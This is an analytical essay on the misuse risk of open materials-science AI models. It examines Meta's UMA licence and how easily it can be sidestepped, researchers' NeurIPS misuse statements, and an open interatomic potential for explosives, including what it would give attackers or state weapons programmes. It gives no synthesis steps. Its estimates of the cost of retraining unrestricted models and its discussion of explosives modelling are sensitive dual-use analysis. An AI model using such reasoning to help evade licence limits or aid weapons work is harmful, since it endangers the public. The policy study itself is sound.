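Meta does not say who, if anyone, checks the identity form. It warns that people who fill it in incorrectly may lose access, so there may be some screening. The form asks for a legal name, a date of birth and a company's registration details, which are the details needed to check someone against a sanctions list. Its instructions don't mention any question about how the applicant plans to use the model. The form is therefore probably meant more for complying with trade rules than for preventing dangerous chemistry.

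The form also applies only to people who download from Meta's page. Anyone who has the weights may give them to others, as long as they include the licence. The recipients are bound by the same terms but haven't given Meta their names.

Meta cannot see how people use the models after downloading them. The licence states that Meta "does not process any information" about this use. It gives Meta no right to inspect and places no duty on users to report. Meta asks people to email it about violations, so it would normally learn of one only if a colleague of the user reported it or the user published the work.

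The penalty in the licence is also light. Meta may end the agreement, and the user must then stop using the weights and delete them, though nobody would confirm the deletion. The licence sets no fine, but Meta could sue in a Californian court. Someone developing a weapon illegally already faces criminal penalties, and the licence adds very little to them.

The conditions affect people who care about contracts. A defence contractor's lawyers would probably tell its chemists not to use UMA, and a university might do the same for a project with military funding. The form also leaves a record that could help investigators. The terms are reasonable if Meta wanted to keep its name out of weapons work and limit its legal exposure, but they would do little to stop a determined person from misusing the models.

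### Training an unrestricted equivalent

A more basic weakness is that people can train a new model on the CC BY data with MIT-licensed code instead of using Meta's weights. They then never accept the FAIR Chemistry License, so its list of forbidden uses doesn't apply to them. They must credit the data and obey the law, but they can release the new weights on any terms they like.

The cost is within reach of a company or a well-funded university group. Wood and colleagues estimated that the main stage of UMA's training would take on the order of 10²² arithmetic operations. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ per second at low precision. If training achieves a tenth of that speed, it needs

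10²² / 10¹⁴ = 10⁸ seconds ≈ 28,000 GPU-hours

or about $56,000 at the $2 per hour assumed earlier for MACE-MP-0. This could easily be wrong by a factor of several, and it leaves out failed runs, the final stage of training and the salaries of people who know how to do it. *UniFFBench* (2025), a comparison of universal potentials against laboratory measurements, lists UMA's probable dependence on massive computing power as its limitation. But even several times this figure would be small beside the $66 million estimated above for OMol25's calculations. Meta gave away the expensive part and attached its conditions to the part that is relatively cheap to replace.

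A smaller project can get by with less. Levine and colleagues used 32 H100 chips for their small model and 64 for their medium one. They also published a subset of about 4 million structures, on which they trained for 80 passes, compared with 12 passes through the full dataset of about 100 million at the time. That comes to

(4 × 80) / (100 × 12) ≈ 27%

of the training examples. For the small model, the average error in the relative energies of a molecule's different shapes was 0.16 kcal/mol with the subset and 0.10 with the full data. Both are well within the 1 kcal/mol that chemists usually consider accurate.

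Other developers have trained models on Meta's data. Orbital Materials used OMat24 to train a version of Orb v3 and released it under Apache 2.0, which does not ban military use. Orb v3 scores 0.905 on Matbench Discovery, compared with 0.913 for UMA-S-1.1, and the OMat24 version runs almost twice as fast as the original UMA-S for 1,000 atoms. Orb v3 is therefore a close substitute for UMA in work on crystals, without Meta's conditions. MACE-OMAT-0, also trained on OMat24, is for academic use only, so its license restricts commercial use more than Meta's does.

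For molecules, substitutes for UMA vary more in quality. MACE-OMOL-L-0, trained on the first version of OMol25, has an average error of 6.9 kcal/mol for the energy between a protein and a molecule bound to it, compared with 3.0 for UMA-S-1.1. But when the OMol25 team trained GemNet-OC, a 2022 network design, on the same data, its error was only 0.45, although it did worse than UMA at predicting the shapes of flexible molecules. An outsider using an older public design could therefore match or beat UMA on some tasks but fall short on others.

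The limits on countries have the same problem. DPA-4.1-Max, which leads Matbench Discovery, belongs to a series that researchers in Beijing started. The restriction may have inconvenienced Chinese researchers, but it didn't keep them from the front of the field. The published reactions to Meta's releases are mostly about the data and the models' accuracy. *UniFFBench*'s profile of UMA, for example, doesn't mention the licence. Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that all of OMol25, including the first models, would be "open to the public", which is true of the data but overstates how open the weights are.

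### Did Meta leave out weapons-related data?

Albergotti also reported that Meta had "deliberately left out data" that could help people develop biological or radiological weapons. If so, this precaution would be harder to evade than a licence. But the article gives no source and doesn't describe the missing data. The OMol25 paper has long appendices on how the team chose, generated and filtered the structures, and these should show some sign of such an exclusion.

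OMol25 contains no elements heavier than bismuth, which excludes uranium, plutonium and the other actinides. This appears to support the claim about radiological weapons, especially since Architector could have built structures containing actinides; Taylor's group has used it mainly for those and rare earths. But Levine and colleagues list the missing elements as a gap in coverage, alongside polymers, and hope that users' experience will guide future datasets. They also explain that the standard set of functions they used to describe electrons supports only elements 1 to 83.

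The dataset includes the lighter radioactive elements technetium and promethium, neither of which has a stable isotope. The team's source had no data on promethium complexes, so they used the settings for its neighbour samarium. This extra work also suggests that they were not trying to keep out radioactive materials. DFT does not distinguish between isotopes, so calculations on ordinary caesium or cobalt describe the chemistry of their radioactive forms equally well.

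The omission does not seem to extend to Meta's other data. OMat24 covers nearly the same elements as MPtrj, which spans 89. At least six of those must be heavier than bismuth (element 83), and all such elements are radioactive. This seems to conflict with a caption in Wood and colleagues' paper that describes UMA's combined training data as covering nearly all of chemistry except the radioactive elements. Neither paper presents a missing element as a safety measure.

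The biological part has even less support. The team started with every suitable entry in a large public database of proteins and the molecules that bind to them, as it stood on 31 May 2024. They then removed duplicates and any structures with more than 350 atoms or inconsistent charges. They kept metal-containing proteins out of the main training set, but only to test the models on them. The appendices describe no filter for toxins or for proteins from dangerous viruses and bacteria.

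One filter does concern hazardous substances, though not the kinds that Semafor mentioned. While generating a library of about 149,000 small molecules resembling those in electrolytes, the team removed some with chemical features typical of energetic materials. They didn't explain why. The reason may have been safety, but unstable molecules would also make poor battery ingredients, and the same step removed many molecules that merely had unusual bonds. The filter applied only to this library, and the team recomputed several older public datasets without modifying them.

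Nothing in Wood and colleagues' paper, its appendices or the download pages confirms that Meta left out data to prevent biological or radiological weapons, though Albergotti may have been relying on something Meta's staff said in an interview. The closest statement is in the paper's limitations section, where Wood and colleagues acknowledge that misuse is possible and say they reduced the risk by training on datasets "designed for applications beneficial to society". That describes choosing subjects such as batteries and carbon capture, not removing dangerous data.

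## Why authors judge the misuse risk to be low

Wood and colleagues acknowledged in their UMA paper that the model could be misused, but thought their choice of datasets reduced the risk. Researchers who publish at machine-learning conferences often have to address misuse too, if only in a sentence or two. Their answers give a fair idea of why people in the field consider materials models safe to release.

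### The safeguards question

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the main venues for machine-learning research, requires authors to attach a checklist of 16 questions to every paper. One question covers safeguards for releasing data or models "that have a high risk for misuse", with language models, image generators and scraped datasets as examples. Authors answer Yes, No or N/A and add a short justification. In its guidelines, NeurIPS suggests usage rules, restricted access or safety filters for high-risk models, but acknowledges that many papers don't need such safeguards.

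This wording makes N/A the easy answer. On this question, N/A means that the paper poses no such risks. An author who thinks a model carries a small or uncertain risk has no good way to record that view, because answering Yes requires safeguards and answering No comes close to admitting to releasing a high-risk model without any. According to the conference's instructions to authors, which Tan, Wu and colleagues (2026) left in *MCSA*, No and N/A are generally not grounds for rejection. Reviewers see the answers and can take them into account, but authors have little reason to volunteer a concern.

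The form's examples also steer authors away from thinking about chemistry. Those in a neighbouring question on broader impacts include disinformation, fake profiles, surveillance, fairness, privacy and security, and none of the specific examples involves a physical substance.

### What seven teams answered

The seven papers discussed here date from 2025 and 2026. They illustrate the reasons researchers give, but they can't show how common each reason is.

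Four of the teams filled in the NeurIPS checklist. Wang, Hu and colleagues (*Compact SO(3) Equivariant Atomistic Foundation Models via Structural Pruning*, 2026) found a way to shrink trained potentials such as MACE-MP-0. Tan and colleagues changed how potentials combine information from near and distant atoms. Nourollah, Leoni and colleagues (*Benchmarking Compositional Generalisation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, 2026) tested whether potentials can handle molecules absent from their training data. Rincón, González and colleagues (*Quantitative Assessment of Crystal Structure Prediction*, 2026) compared models that predict a crystal's structure from its chemical formula, and released one of their own.

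The other three teams built generative models and wrote free-form statements. *Kinetic Langevin Diffusion for Crystalline Materials Generation* (Cornet, Bergamin and colleagues, 2025) and *MiAD* (Okhotin, Kazeev and colleagues, 2025) present diffusion models. The MiAD model can add or remove atoms while it generates a crystal. *CrystalReasoner* (Wu, Falletta and colleagues, 2026) presents a language model that writes out the coordinates of a crystal in response to a written request.

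| Team | Judgement | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | No high risk, so ordinary open-source practice is enough | Simulation tools are specialised scientific instruments |
| Tan and colleagues | No such risks | The work is physics and materials science |
| Nourollah and colleagues | No foreseeable misuse risk | None |
| Rincón and colleagues | No significant risk, though better models could speed up the design of undesirable materials | Predictions need experimental validation, and the datasets are already public |
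| Cornet and colleagues | Unintended applications are possible | The gap between prediction and synthesis acts as a safeguard |
| Wu and colleagues | Low risk of harmful use | The model covers small inorganic crystals, gives no synthesis route and adds nothing to public codes |
| Okhotin and colleagues | Hazardous or environmentally harmful materials are possible "without strong oversight" | None for thinking the risk low |

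Some of these answers are very weak. Wang and colleagues see no direct path to harm because simulation tools do not lend themselves to "surveillance or disinformation", two of the form's own examples. Uranium centrifuges don't either, yet they can be used to make nuclear weapons. Tan and colleagues' appeal to their field fails for a similar reason, since physics research led to those weapons. They would have done better to point out how small their improvement is. Their method cut the energy error of the strongest network they tested by about 8% on unfamiliar crystals, and it is hard to see how that could matter to a malicious user.

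Nourollah and colleagues' dataset consists of simple chain molecules such as alkanes, alcohols and amines, which they could have cited as a reason to judge the misuse risk low. Their checklist answer on misuse covers only the dataset and the software for producing it, although they report elsewhere in the checklist that they also released fine-tuned model weights.

Rincón and colleagues state in their answer on ethics that the research poses no foreseeable risks to safety or security, but they name a risk in the next answer. Okhotin and colleagues give the plainest warning of the seven but do not say who should provide the oversight. Both teams published their code openly, so naming a risk does not seem to have changed what they released.

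The better explanations for judging the risk low rely on three arguments: knowing a material's structure does not tell someone how to make it, making and testing it takes skill and equipment, and existing software can already do the same work as the models. Two other arguments, which none of the seven teams states outright, are that materials do not spread like pathogens and that the models have no information about toxicity or the user's intentions.

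### A structure is not a recipe

Wu and colleagues point out that CrystalReasoner "emits a structure and never a synthesis route". Its output is a text file with the shape of the unit cell and the positions of at most 20 atoms. A chemist who wants the substance still has to work out how to make it.

How much the difficulty of synthesis protects against misuse depends on the material. Many oxides form when a chemist grinds the right powders together and heats them, so the formula already suggests much of the recipe. Other compounds form only at high pressure or through a delicate sequence of steps, so knowing the structure helps much less. Even oxides can be hard to make. Microsoft's experts chose four of MatterGen's candidates to synthesise, and only one attempt succeeded.

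The argument also applies only to a single release, not to everything a user can combine with it. Chemists have had software that plans routes to organic molecules for years, and A-Lab's software proposes recipes for inorganic powders. The developer of a synthesis-planning model could not use this argument to answer "no risk" on the checklist, because such a model supplies the recipe. That developer might argue instead that the model suggests no new targets. This developer and the developer of a materials discovery model would then both be right about their own work, but each would be relying on the absence of a piece that the other provides, and nobody would have assessed the two models together. This is easy to miss because the checklist covers one paper at a time.

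The argument that misuse risk is low is sound for a model that only proposes or simulates structures, as long as planning synthesis routes for the same class of materials remains difficult. It weakens as route planning improves, even if the structure model doesn't change.

### Making and testing take skill and equipment

Cornet and colleagues call the gap between predicting a material and synthesising it "a natural safeguard". Rincón and colleagues make much the same point and add that someone also has to characterise the product, which means establishing what it is and how it behaves. Laboratory results support them. Even with hand-picked targets and trained chemists, Prein and colleagues failed to make more than half of the compounds they attempted.

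This safeguard works best against a person with a computer and no laboratory. It does little against a government programme, a company or a well-equipped university group, but these organisations already employ people who can run DFT, so a new model adds less to what they can do. These are the two groups most often imagined as misusers, and the model gives neither much help. The harder case is a competent chemist with a modest laboratory and no training in computation, who could make some of the proposed materials but could not easily have found them alone.

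Someone who wants to cause harm may also need less testing than a scientist does. The dispute over A-Lab was about whether the atoms in its samples were ordered as predicted. That is very important for a claim of discovery, but someone who only wants a substance with a certain effect may not care about it.

Automation could weaken the safeguard further. If robotic laboratories become reliable and accept outside orders, a customer will need money but little manual skill. They are not yet reliable enough, since A-Lab's critics and its own team agreed that a person could analyse the samples better. Automation would also let a laboratory's operator see every order and refuse one, whereas nobody oversees a chemist working alone. Whether automation makes misuse easier or harder would depend on how carefully operators check their customers.

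Cornet and colleagues limit their conclusion to "the immediate term". That limit is sensible, but an open release is permanent. If the synthesis gap narrows in ten years, it will narrow for models released in 2025 too, and much of materials science is trying to narrow it. A developer who relies on this argument has to believe either that the gap will last or that the model will be obsolete by the time it closes. Any one model is quite likely to be obsolete by then, but a better open model will probably have replaced it.

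### Existing software can already do the calculation

Wu and colleagues also argue that CrystalReasoner adds no capability beyond the public structure-prediction codes they compared it with. Unlike most of the answers in the table, this claim about marginal risk can be checked against the paper's own results.

The CrystalReasoner team generated 10,240 structures with its method and the same number with each of two earlier language-model methods, which it rebuilt for the comparison. About 3.7% of CrystalReasoner's structures were stable, unique and new, compared with 2.5% for the better of the earlier methods. "Stable" means on or below the convex hull according to Microsoft's MatterSim, and "new" means absent from the roughly 24,000 crystals in the training set. When the structures are compared with a much larger reference collection, the counts fall to 17 for CrystalReasoner and 9 and 2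 for the earlier methods. A lead of eight structures in about ten thousand is little help for misuse, so the team's claim that the risk is low is reasonable on this evidence.

The claim is still an odd one for a research paper to make. Researchers have to persuade reviewers that their model is better than earlier ones, then assure them a few pages later that it adds nothing a misuser would want. Both can be true if the improvement is small, but they can't both remain true indefinitely. Suppose each of ten successive releases makes a certain search 20% cheaper. Every team could fairly state that its own model changes little. Together, though, the ten releases reduce the cost to

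0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

of what it was, a saving of almost 90%. Comparing each model only with the one before it will never reveal this. An assessment of marginal risk needs a fixed starting point, such as the tools available before universal potentials existed.

Speed makes the largest difference to people with few resources. At Levine and colleagues' half an hour per structure for DFT, and an assumed half-second for a trained potential, a search through 100,000 candidates on one computer takes

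100,000 × 0.5 hours = 50,000 hours ≈ 5.7 years with DFT

100,000 × 0.5 seconds = 50,000 seconds ≈ 14 hours with the potential

An organisation with 1,000 computers could finish the DFT search in about two days, so the potential would make little difference to it. An individual could not feasibly complete that search with DFT, but could do it overnight with the potential. The argument that DFT can do the same calculation, only more slowly, is therefore good for large organisations but poor for small ones.

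Wang and colleagues' work shows how the computing these models need keeps falling. Their method estimates how much removing each internal feature of a trained potential would change the predicted energy, removes the features that matter least, and retrains the rest. The smaller models need 2.5 to 4 times less computing to train than equivalents built from scratch, and they can run 2.7 times faster. The method is useful and has no harmful purpose. Wang and colleagues state that no special safeguards are necessary, but each further reduction of this kind makes that slightly less true of the field.

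The skill required is falling too. A DFT user has to choose a functional and dozens of settings and recognise when a calculation has gone wrong, whereas CrystalReasoner accepts a request in ordinary language. Wu and colleagues trained it from a public language model in fewer than 40 GPU-hours, which would cost less than $80 at the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier.

But running a model is easier than knowing when its predictions are reliable. In Nourollah and colleagues' tests, errors were often about ten times larger on unfamiliar molecules than on familiar ones, and starting from a potential trained on millions of structures did not meaningfully help. The molecules were ordinary, chosen so that a model that had learned the underlying physics should have handled them. An expert would check such predictions with DFT, but a novice would probably accept them and waste months in the laboratory.

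### A material does not reproduce

A pathogen can multiply after its release, so a small amount can harm people far away whom the attacker never meant to reach, while a harmful material stays at the quantity somebody made. To double the harm, a producer generally has to make and deliver about twice as much, which takes more raw materials and time and gives others more chances to notice. This is the best reason to treat materials models differently from models that design viruses or proteins, because it limits the worst case however good the models become.

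The argument that materials can't reproduce concerns how severe misuse would be, not how likely it is. Poisons don't reproduce either, yet they have killed large numbers of people. Explosives need separate treatment because they do their damage in one event. Model weights are also much easier to copy and distribute worldwide than any substance, so the number of people able to look for a harmful material can grow.

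Materials can also spread through trade. Manufacturers put asbestos, a group of natural crystalline minerals, into buildings around the world before governments restricted it. Leaded petrol and the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer have similar histories. This was not misuse in the ordinary sense, because people were using the products as intended. Okhotin and colleagues' mention of environmentally harmful materials fits this pattern better than sabotage, and the NeurIPS guidelines also cover harm from technology that works as intended. Safety testing before a product goes on sale is a more direct remedy than withholding a model's weights, since a company could find a similarly harmful material without AI.

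### The models know nothing of toxicity or intent

An interatomic potential predicts energy and forces, which don't indicate whether a substance is poisonous. Toxicity depends on dose, solubility, particle size and how the substance reacts in the body, little of which can be determined from a unit cell. Textbooks already list arsenic, thallium and mercury as toxic, so a person who wanted a poison would gain very little from a crystal model.

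A user can supply the knowledge a model lacks. MatterGen's developers did this for a good purpose when they blocked toxic elements in one run. Users can also steer a generative model toward a property if they have suitable labels or a way to calculate it, as Wu and colleagues did for stiffness and thermal expansion. In a 2022 experiment, Urbina and colleagues changed a drug-discovery model to generate toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. But steering only works for properties that people have measured or can compute, and nobody has measured the toxicity of crystals that haven't been made. The argument therefore holds up fairly well for toxicity, but it is weaker for harmful properties that follow more directly from energy and structure.

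An interatomic potential receives only elements and coordinates, which look the same whether the user is designing a battery or something harmful. Its developer therefore can't train it to refuse dangerous requests, as a chatbot's developer can, and this makes misuse harder to prevent. Of the safeguards in the NeurIPS guidelines, usage rules and restricted access remain. Developers can also limit what the model covers.

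Limits on coverage are not a common standard either. Cornet and colleagues trained their model on a version of the Materials Project data that included the radioactive elements MatterGen's team had removed. They mention this only as a technical difference that complicates comparing the two models.

### Whether anyone has measured the risk

Critics, many of them concerned mainly with biology, object that developers release scientific models without first evaluating what a malicious user could do with them. The seven papers partly support this objection, since every team gave a judgement about misuse risk but none cited a misuse test to support it. Microsoft's documentation for MatterGen doesn't include such a test either, though unpublished ones may exist.

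Demanding a full evaluation for every paper would be unreasonable. Neither Tan and colleagues' 8% improvement nor a benchmark of alkanes justifies one. The case is much stronger for widely used models that others adapt, such as MACE-MP-0, MatterGen and UMA. One careful test of each would let later researchers cite evidence instead of their own impressions.

Such a test would compare what people can achieve with the model and without it. MatterGen's developers have run roughly this experiment for a harmless property. Given the same limit on DFT calculations, MatterGen found about 3.4 times as many distinct compositions of very stiff materials as a search through known structures. This measures how much the model adds for one task, although only in calculation and only for experts.

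For a misuse evaluation, testers would also need to recruit people with different backgrounds, including chemists who have never run a simulation, because the benefit probably varies more between groups of users than between models. Half of each group would get the new model, and everyone would have the databases, DFT programs and older models that were public on a chosen date. The testers would compare the time and money each group spent and count the candidates that passed an independent check. They would also have to try fine-tuned versions of the new model.

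A high benchmark score for typical materials is weak evidence of whether a model would help with one particular unusual substance. Rincón and colleagues found that no model was best on every measure, and that models which placed atoms accurately did not reliably produce physically plausible crystals.

The comparison should extend into the laboratory if possible, because the difficulty of synthesis may cancel much of the model's benefit. Suppose a chemist can attempt four materials a month. A model that lengthens the list of candidates from 40 to 400 doesn't change that limit. It helps only if the longer list contains targets that are easier to make or more likely to work. Cornet and colleagues hope that the difficulty of synthesis will limit the model's benefit. The results would support this if the chemist succeeded about equally often with either list, but not if the longer list made success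 much more frequent.

The testers could not safely use a dangerous property, because a successful test would produce a list of the materials they wanted to keep out of circulation. They would need a harmless property that is about as hard to search for and to achieve in the laboratory. Choosing it may be the hardest part of designing the test, because nobody can confirm that the two tasks are equally hard without carrying out the dangerous one.

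## An open potential for energetic materials

Energetic materials are explosives, propellants and pyrotechnics, which store chemical energy and release it quickly. They are used in quarrying, airbags, space rockets and weapons. They are a hard test for the view that materials models carry little misuse risk, because their stored energy makes them dangerous and interatomic potentials calculate energy. In 2025 a research group in Beijing published a potential built for energetic materials and put it online for anyone to download.

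### What the potential predicts

*A General Neural Network Potential for Energetic Materials* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an interatomic potential, the same type of model as MACE-MP-0, for substances made of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen. Wen, Han and their colleagues work at the State Key Laboratory of Explosion Science and Safety Protection, part of the Beijing Institute of Technology.

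The team used the potential to predict the unit cell dimensions of 20 known energetic materials, how their crystals respond to compression, and how their molecules break down when heated. Predicting the breakdown is the hardest, because the potential has to stay accurate while bonds break and new molecules form. Cambridge's MACE-OFF23, by contrast, is only meant for molecules that don't react.

Researchers could already simulate this kind of breakdown with DFT or with reactive force fields, which compute the energy from formulas designed and fitted by hand. The force fields are much faster than DFT but less reliable. Wen and colleagues wanted accuracy close to DFT's with less computation.

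They checked the potential's energies and forces against DFT, its crystal structures against laboratory measurements, and its breakdown products against published experiments. Nineteen of the 20 materials had a measured crystal structure. For 18 of those, the potential gave a cell volume closer to the measurement than the reactive force field did. DFT was closer still for 17 of them, so the potential's advantage over DFT is its speed.

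All 20 materials were in the final model's training data, though, so most of these tests show how accurate it is on familiar materials. The team also tested earlier versions on materials not yet in their training data. The first of these tests gave an average error of more than 1 eV/atom, ten times the margin that MatterGen's developers allow for a "stable" crystal. The errors fell as the training data grew, but the third unfamiliar material still had an average error of about 0.33 eV/atom, five times the largest average error for any material in the final training set.

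It is therefore unclear how well the potential would model a new explosive. On this evidence, it is mainly a tool for studying existing explosives, though its developers write that the work promises to "accelerate the development and application" of energetic materials.

### What the paper says about access and misuse

In the paper's abstract, Wen and colleagues link to a public GitHub repository and say they are open-sourcing the model to help further research and practical applications. They don't mention a licence there or set conditions on who may download the model. The statements at the end of the paper cover funding and competing interests but not misuse. Most of the funding came from China's national science foundation and the laboratory itself.

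*Migration as a Probe* (2025), which fitted force fields to a single chromium-doped telluride, had to answer a question about safeguards on a form required by NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. It answered that the work "poses no direct risks for misuse". A team working on explosives did not have to answer that question, because chemistry papers don't need the form.

The silence may not be an oversight, since specialists in explosives already know that explosives are dangerous, and many of them see military use as a reason to do the research. Zhang, Guo and Yao (2023) begin the abstract of *Deep Potential Molecular Dynamics Study of Chapman-Jouguet Detonation Events of Energetic Materials*, a paper on an earlier potential, by calling detonation "of great importance for military applications".

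Meta bans military use of UMA, a general-purpose model that its developers describe in terms of batteries, catalysts and drugs. It is a little strange, then, that the paper on the interatomic potential for explosives mentions no comparable restriction.

### Why crystal-discovery models mostly miss explosives

Models such as GNoME and MatterGen are unlikely to propose an explosive, mainly because explosives must lie far above the convex hull. According to *The role of decomposition reactions in assessing first-principles predictions of solid stability* (2018), a compound's height above the hull is the energy it would release by breaking down into the most stable competing compounds, and explosives release a great deal of energy when they break down.

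Take an imaginary compound with a formation energy of −0.30 eV/atom. Suppose the most stable mixture of the same atoms, made up of small and very stable molecules, averages −0.80 eV/atom. The compound's height above the hull is then

−0.30 − (−0.80) = 0.50 eV/atom

This is five times the 0.1 eV/atom cut-off that MatterGen's team used, and the cut-off for GNoME's list is close to zero. The 0.1 figure is also common elsewhere, for example in *Conditional Generative Models Enable Targeted Exploration of MAX Phase Design Space* (2026), a search for layered carbides and nitrides.

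Height above the hull measures how much energy a compound stores, not how fast that energy can escape, so a compound high above the hull is not necessarily an energetic material. In *Predicting the Thermodynamic Limits of Metal–Organic Framework Metastability*, for example, only 5 of 20,373 frameworks sit on the hull, yet chemists routinely make these materials and use them to store gases.

The stability filter is meant to save laboratory time, not to provide safety. It discards compounds that probably can't be made, including many harmless ones. *Physical descriptor for the Gibbs energy of inorganic crystalline solids* reports that, of the compounds above the hull that laboratories have nevertheless made, 26% are more than 0.1 eV/atom above it at absolute zero. A developer might well loosen the cut-off to recover some of these compounds. That would be scientifically sensible, but it would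 also remove some of the accidental protection against explosives, perhaps without anyone noticing.

The second reason is that most explosives are organic molecular crystals, which are made of whole molecules held together by weak forces. Chemists catalogue these crystals separately from inorganic ones. Metni and colleagues list more than 320,000 structures in the inorganic database that GNoME's team used for comparison, and 1.25 million in its counterpart for organic and metal-organic crystals. People who build inorganic datasets often remove any molecular crystals that slip in. *MC3D* (2025), which describes a database of known inorganic compounds, removed 208,509 structures that contained hydrogen and came only from the one source that includes molecular crystals. The paper acknowledges that this rule may miss some molecular crystals and remove some inorganic ones. It excluded molecular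 crystals because they were outside the project's scope, not for safety reasons.

MatterGen is also limited to 20 atoms per unit cell, which is too few for most organic crystals. A unit cell of table sugar, for example, contains two molecules of 45 atoms each, or 90 atoms.

Both reasons have gaps. Some energetic materials are inorganic, so the second doesn't apply to them. Many propellants and pyrotechnics are mixtures of ingredients that are each stable alone, so a filter that examines one compound at a time will not flag the ingredients. But people have known about such mixtures for centuries, and it is hard to see what a crystal-discovery model would add.

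### Why potentials and molecular datasets are different

None of this protects against misuse of a potential, because the user chooses the arrangement of atoms. The model returns an energy for it, however high, and doesn't discard unstable structures. Developers even seek out high-energy arrangements to train on, as Meta did for OMat24.

Developers also cannot leave out the relevant elements, because carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen make up most drugs, plastics and proteins, and a molecular dataset without them would be useless. MatterGen's team, by contrast, could drop uranium and plutonium with little effect on anyone designing a magnet. *General reactive machine learning potentials for CHON elements* (2025) describes training on more than 17 million structures made of the same four elements as the Beijing potential. Its stated focus is catalysis, synthesis and materials design. Meta's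 OMol25 also covers these elements and includes many reactions, and UMA's training data adds molecular crystals.

A developer could try to filter out molecules that resemble explosives. Levine and colleagues did so for one library within OMol25, though they didn't explain why. Such a filter removes particular molecules but leaves most of the underlying chemistry in the dataset, since fuels and plastics also break down into small, stable gases when they burn.

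A general potential may model explosives inaccurately even if its training data includes the right elements.

The US Office of Naval Research funded *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) through its Energetic Materials Program. The study deals with the reliability of general potentials, and its authors plan to release their model's weights on publication. A sponsor interested in explosives evidently thought it worth paying for methods that help everyone who runs these simulations. This makes "explosives models" hard to define. A rule that covered only potentials with energetic materials in the title would miss most of the relevant research, and one that covered every potential able to handle the four elements would include much of computational chemistry.

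### What an individual attacker would gain

The usual arguments for low risk mostly hold for an individual or a small group, though not always for the usual reasons.

An attacker of this kind doesn't need a new explosive, because known ones have been enough for most attacks. The practical obstacles are getting hold of materials, handling them without an accident and avoiding notice. The Beijing potential helps with none of these. The user has to supply the starting structure, and a simulation of how a crystal breaks down contains no instructions for making the crystal.

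A new explosive would be far harder to make, because someone would have to work out a synthesis that no one has published and then find out how the product behaves. With most materials, a failed experiment wastes only time and ingredients. *Knowledge-Guided Construction of Machine Learning Potentials for Reactive Behavior in Energetic Materials* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes trial-and-error experiments with energetic materials as inherently hazardous, and an amateur's experiments would be more so. The argument that making and testing a material takes skill is therefore stronger for energetic materials than for batteries or magnets.

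Better prediction could weaken it, however. Researchers build models of sensitivity partly so that they can do fewer dangerous tests, and the same models could help amateurs avoid those tests too. For now the effect is probably small, because an amateur would still have to make the substance, and the predictions aren't reliable enough to trust with one's life.

Explosives, like other materials, don't reproduce, so the scale of an attack depends on how much material is used. More than a century of research has only modestly raised the energy that explosives store per kilogram, so a better compound would change that scale much less than the amount of material would.

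The argument that the models contain no information about a substance's harmful properties fails for explosives. A potential estimates the energies of a compound and its products, and the energy stored in an explosive follows fairly directly from these, whereas toxicity does not. But chemists could calculate stored energy long before machine learning, and they already had DFT and reactive force fields for simulating how explosives break down. An open potential therefore adds little to the risk from individuals, who would still face all the other obstacles.

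The added risk from individuals looks small. This judgement is based on the nature of the task, as no one appears to have tested how people perform with and without this potential.

### What a state weapons programme would gain

A state programme has synthetic chemists, test ranges and people who know how to handle explosives, so making and testing a compound, though difficult, is part of its normal work. Small improvements that wouldn't matter to a terrorist could justify years of research for an army, because a missile can carry only so much weight and a munition has to survive years of storage and rough handling.

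There is some evidence of interest from weapons laboratories. In a 2026 paper, Dong and colleagues compared their own new potential with the one from the Beijing Institute of Technology and found theirs better for the single substance they studied. The team includes a researcher at an institute of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons.

This can support arguments for or against open release. The open potential was useful enough for specialists to use as a baseline, but they then built something better for their purpose, so withholding the earlier model would have hindered them little. Major weapons states can run DFT on large computers and train their own potentials, and some have decades of unpublished test results.

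A state with competent explosives chemists but few people who can build such models would probably gain the most. Glomsrud, Bynke and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models*, complain that many national and private laboratories restrict what they share, which leaves few good public datasets of even moderate size. An open potential condenses many thousands of DFT calculations into a file, and so provides part of what those restrictions hold back. Nobody knows how much that would shorten a real programme.

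Weapons laboratories do not keep everything in the field secret, though. Glomsrud and colleagues used a public set of 1,533 impact-sensitivity estimates for 516 compounds, and most of the estimates came from Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory. The laboratory presumably thinks the benefits of sharing this kind of data outweigh the help it gives rivals.

Licences and identity checks are hard to enforce against anyone and would make almost no difference to a state programme. For such programmes, the only choice that matters is whether to publish the weights, and a group that publishes them makes them available to every country.

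### Predicting accidents

The main argument for openness is safety. Glomsrud and colleagues, most of whom work at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, point out that people need to know an explosive's properties to produce, transport, store and destroy it safely. But measuring those properties is itself dangerous. To test sensitivity to impact, an operator typically drops a weight on small samples 25 or 30 times and records which ones explode. A model that gave a reasonably accurate estimate beforehand would let a laboratory take extra care with the most sensitive compounds, or avoid making them.

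The team predicted impact sensitivity, decomposition temperature and crystal density with a general-purpose model for tables of data. Its developers had trained it entirely on artificial tables, and the team gave it published measurements as examples. It beat the best published specialist models on all three properties. The result shows a difficulty with controlling such capabilities by controlling models. Everything specific to explosives came from the public data, and the model itself contained no chemistry that would have led a developer to restrict it.

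More than half of the sensitivity measurements concern just five compounds, so the data is much less informative about unusual substances than its size suggests. If the model wrongly labels a compound as sensitive, a laboratory wastes some effort on precautions, but if it wrongly labels one as safe, someone may be seriously injured. The model gives a range of likely values instead of a single number, which helps, but it would still be reckless to replace the test with a prediction. Laboratories can reasonably use the predictions to decide which tests to do first and how carefully to do them.

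A release also can't offer safety predictions while withholding military ones. A compound that tolerates heat and knocks is safer for factory workers and for people who live near an ammunition depot, and armies want the same properties in their shells.

The safety case is weaker for the Beijing potential than for the Norwegian work. Simulating breakdown under heat may help explain why a stored explosive becomes unstable, and safety is part of the laboratory's name. But Wen and colleagues present their model mainly as an aid to designing and developing energetic materials, and they don't show that it would have prevented an accident. The safety benefit and the benefit to weapons programmes are both plausible but undemonstrated.

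### How language-model developers treat explosives

Developers of language models are much stricter about explosives. In August 2025, Anthropic revised its usage policy to explicitly prohibit using its models to develop high-yield explosives, along with biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policy also ruled out help with conventional weapons and CBRNE weapons, where the E stands for explosives.

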